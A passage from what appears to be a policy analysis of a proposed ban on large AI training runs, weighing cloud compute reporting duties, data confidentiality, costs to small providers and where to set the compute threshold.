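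Monthly reporting would cover every customer that used the equivalent of at least about seven chips running continuously, including many companies with trade secrets and laboratories with unpublished ideas. The reports need only names and hours, but a rival or foreign spy who saw a sudden increase could infer that a group was starting something important. The authority would need tight limits on sharing the data. Canada's law is a partial example because agencies may use the information they collect under its scheme only to administer and enforce the scheme.

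The checks would cost small cloud firms proportionally more than large ones. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance system over millions of customers, while a local provider with 100 H100s may have no compliance staff. If the clause drove such providers out of business, researchers would have fewer places to go after a refusal. A provider that small could supply at most 876,000 GPU-hours a year across all its customers, so lawmakers might let it file a yearly total instead of monthly reports.

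Setting the ban at a higher compute threshold would remove much of the disagreement. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the 600,000 hours allowed to a listed project would be less than 9% of what a banned run needs, and lawmakers could raise both limits and drop many of the reports. At 10²³ FLOP, the laboratory's order alone would provide enough compute for two banned runs, so a small-scale exemption that covered it would largely cancel the ban.
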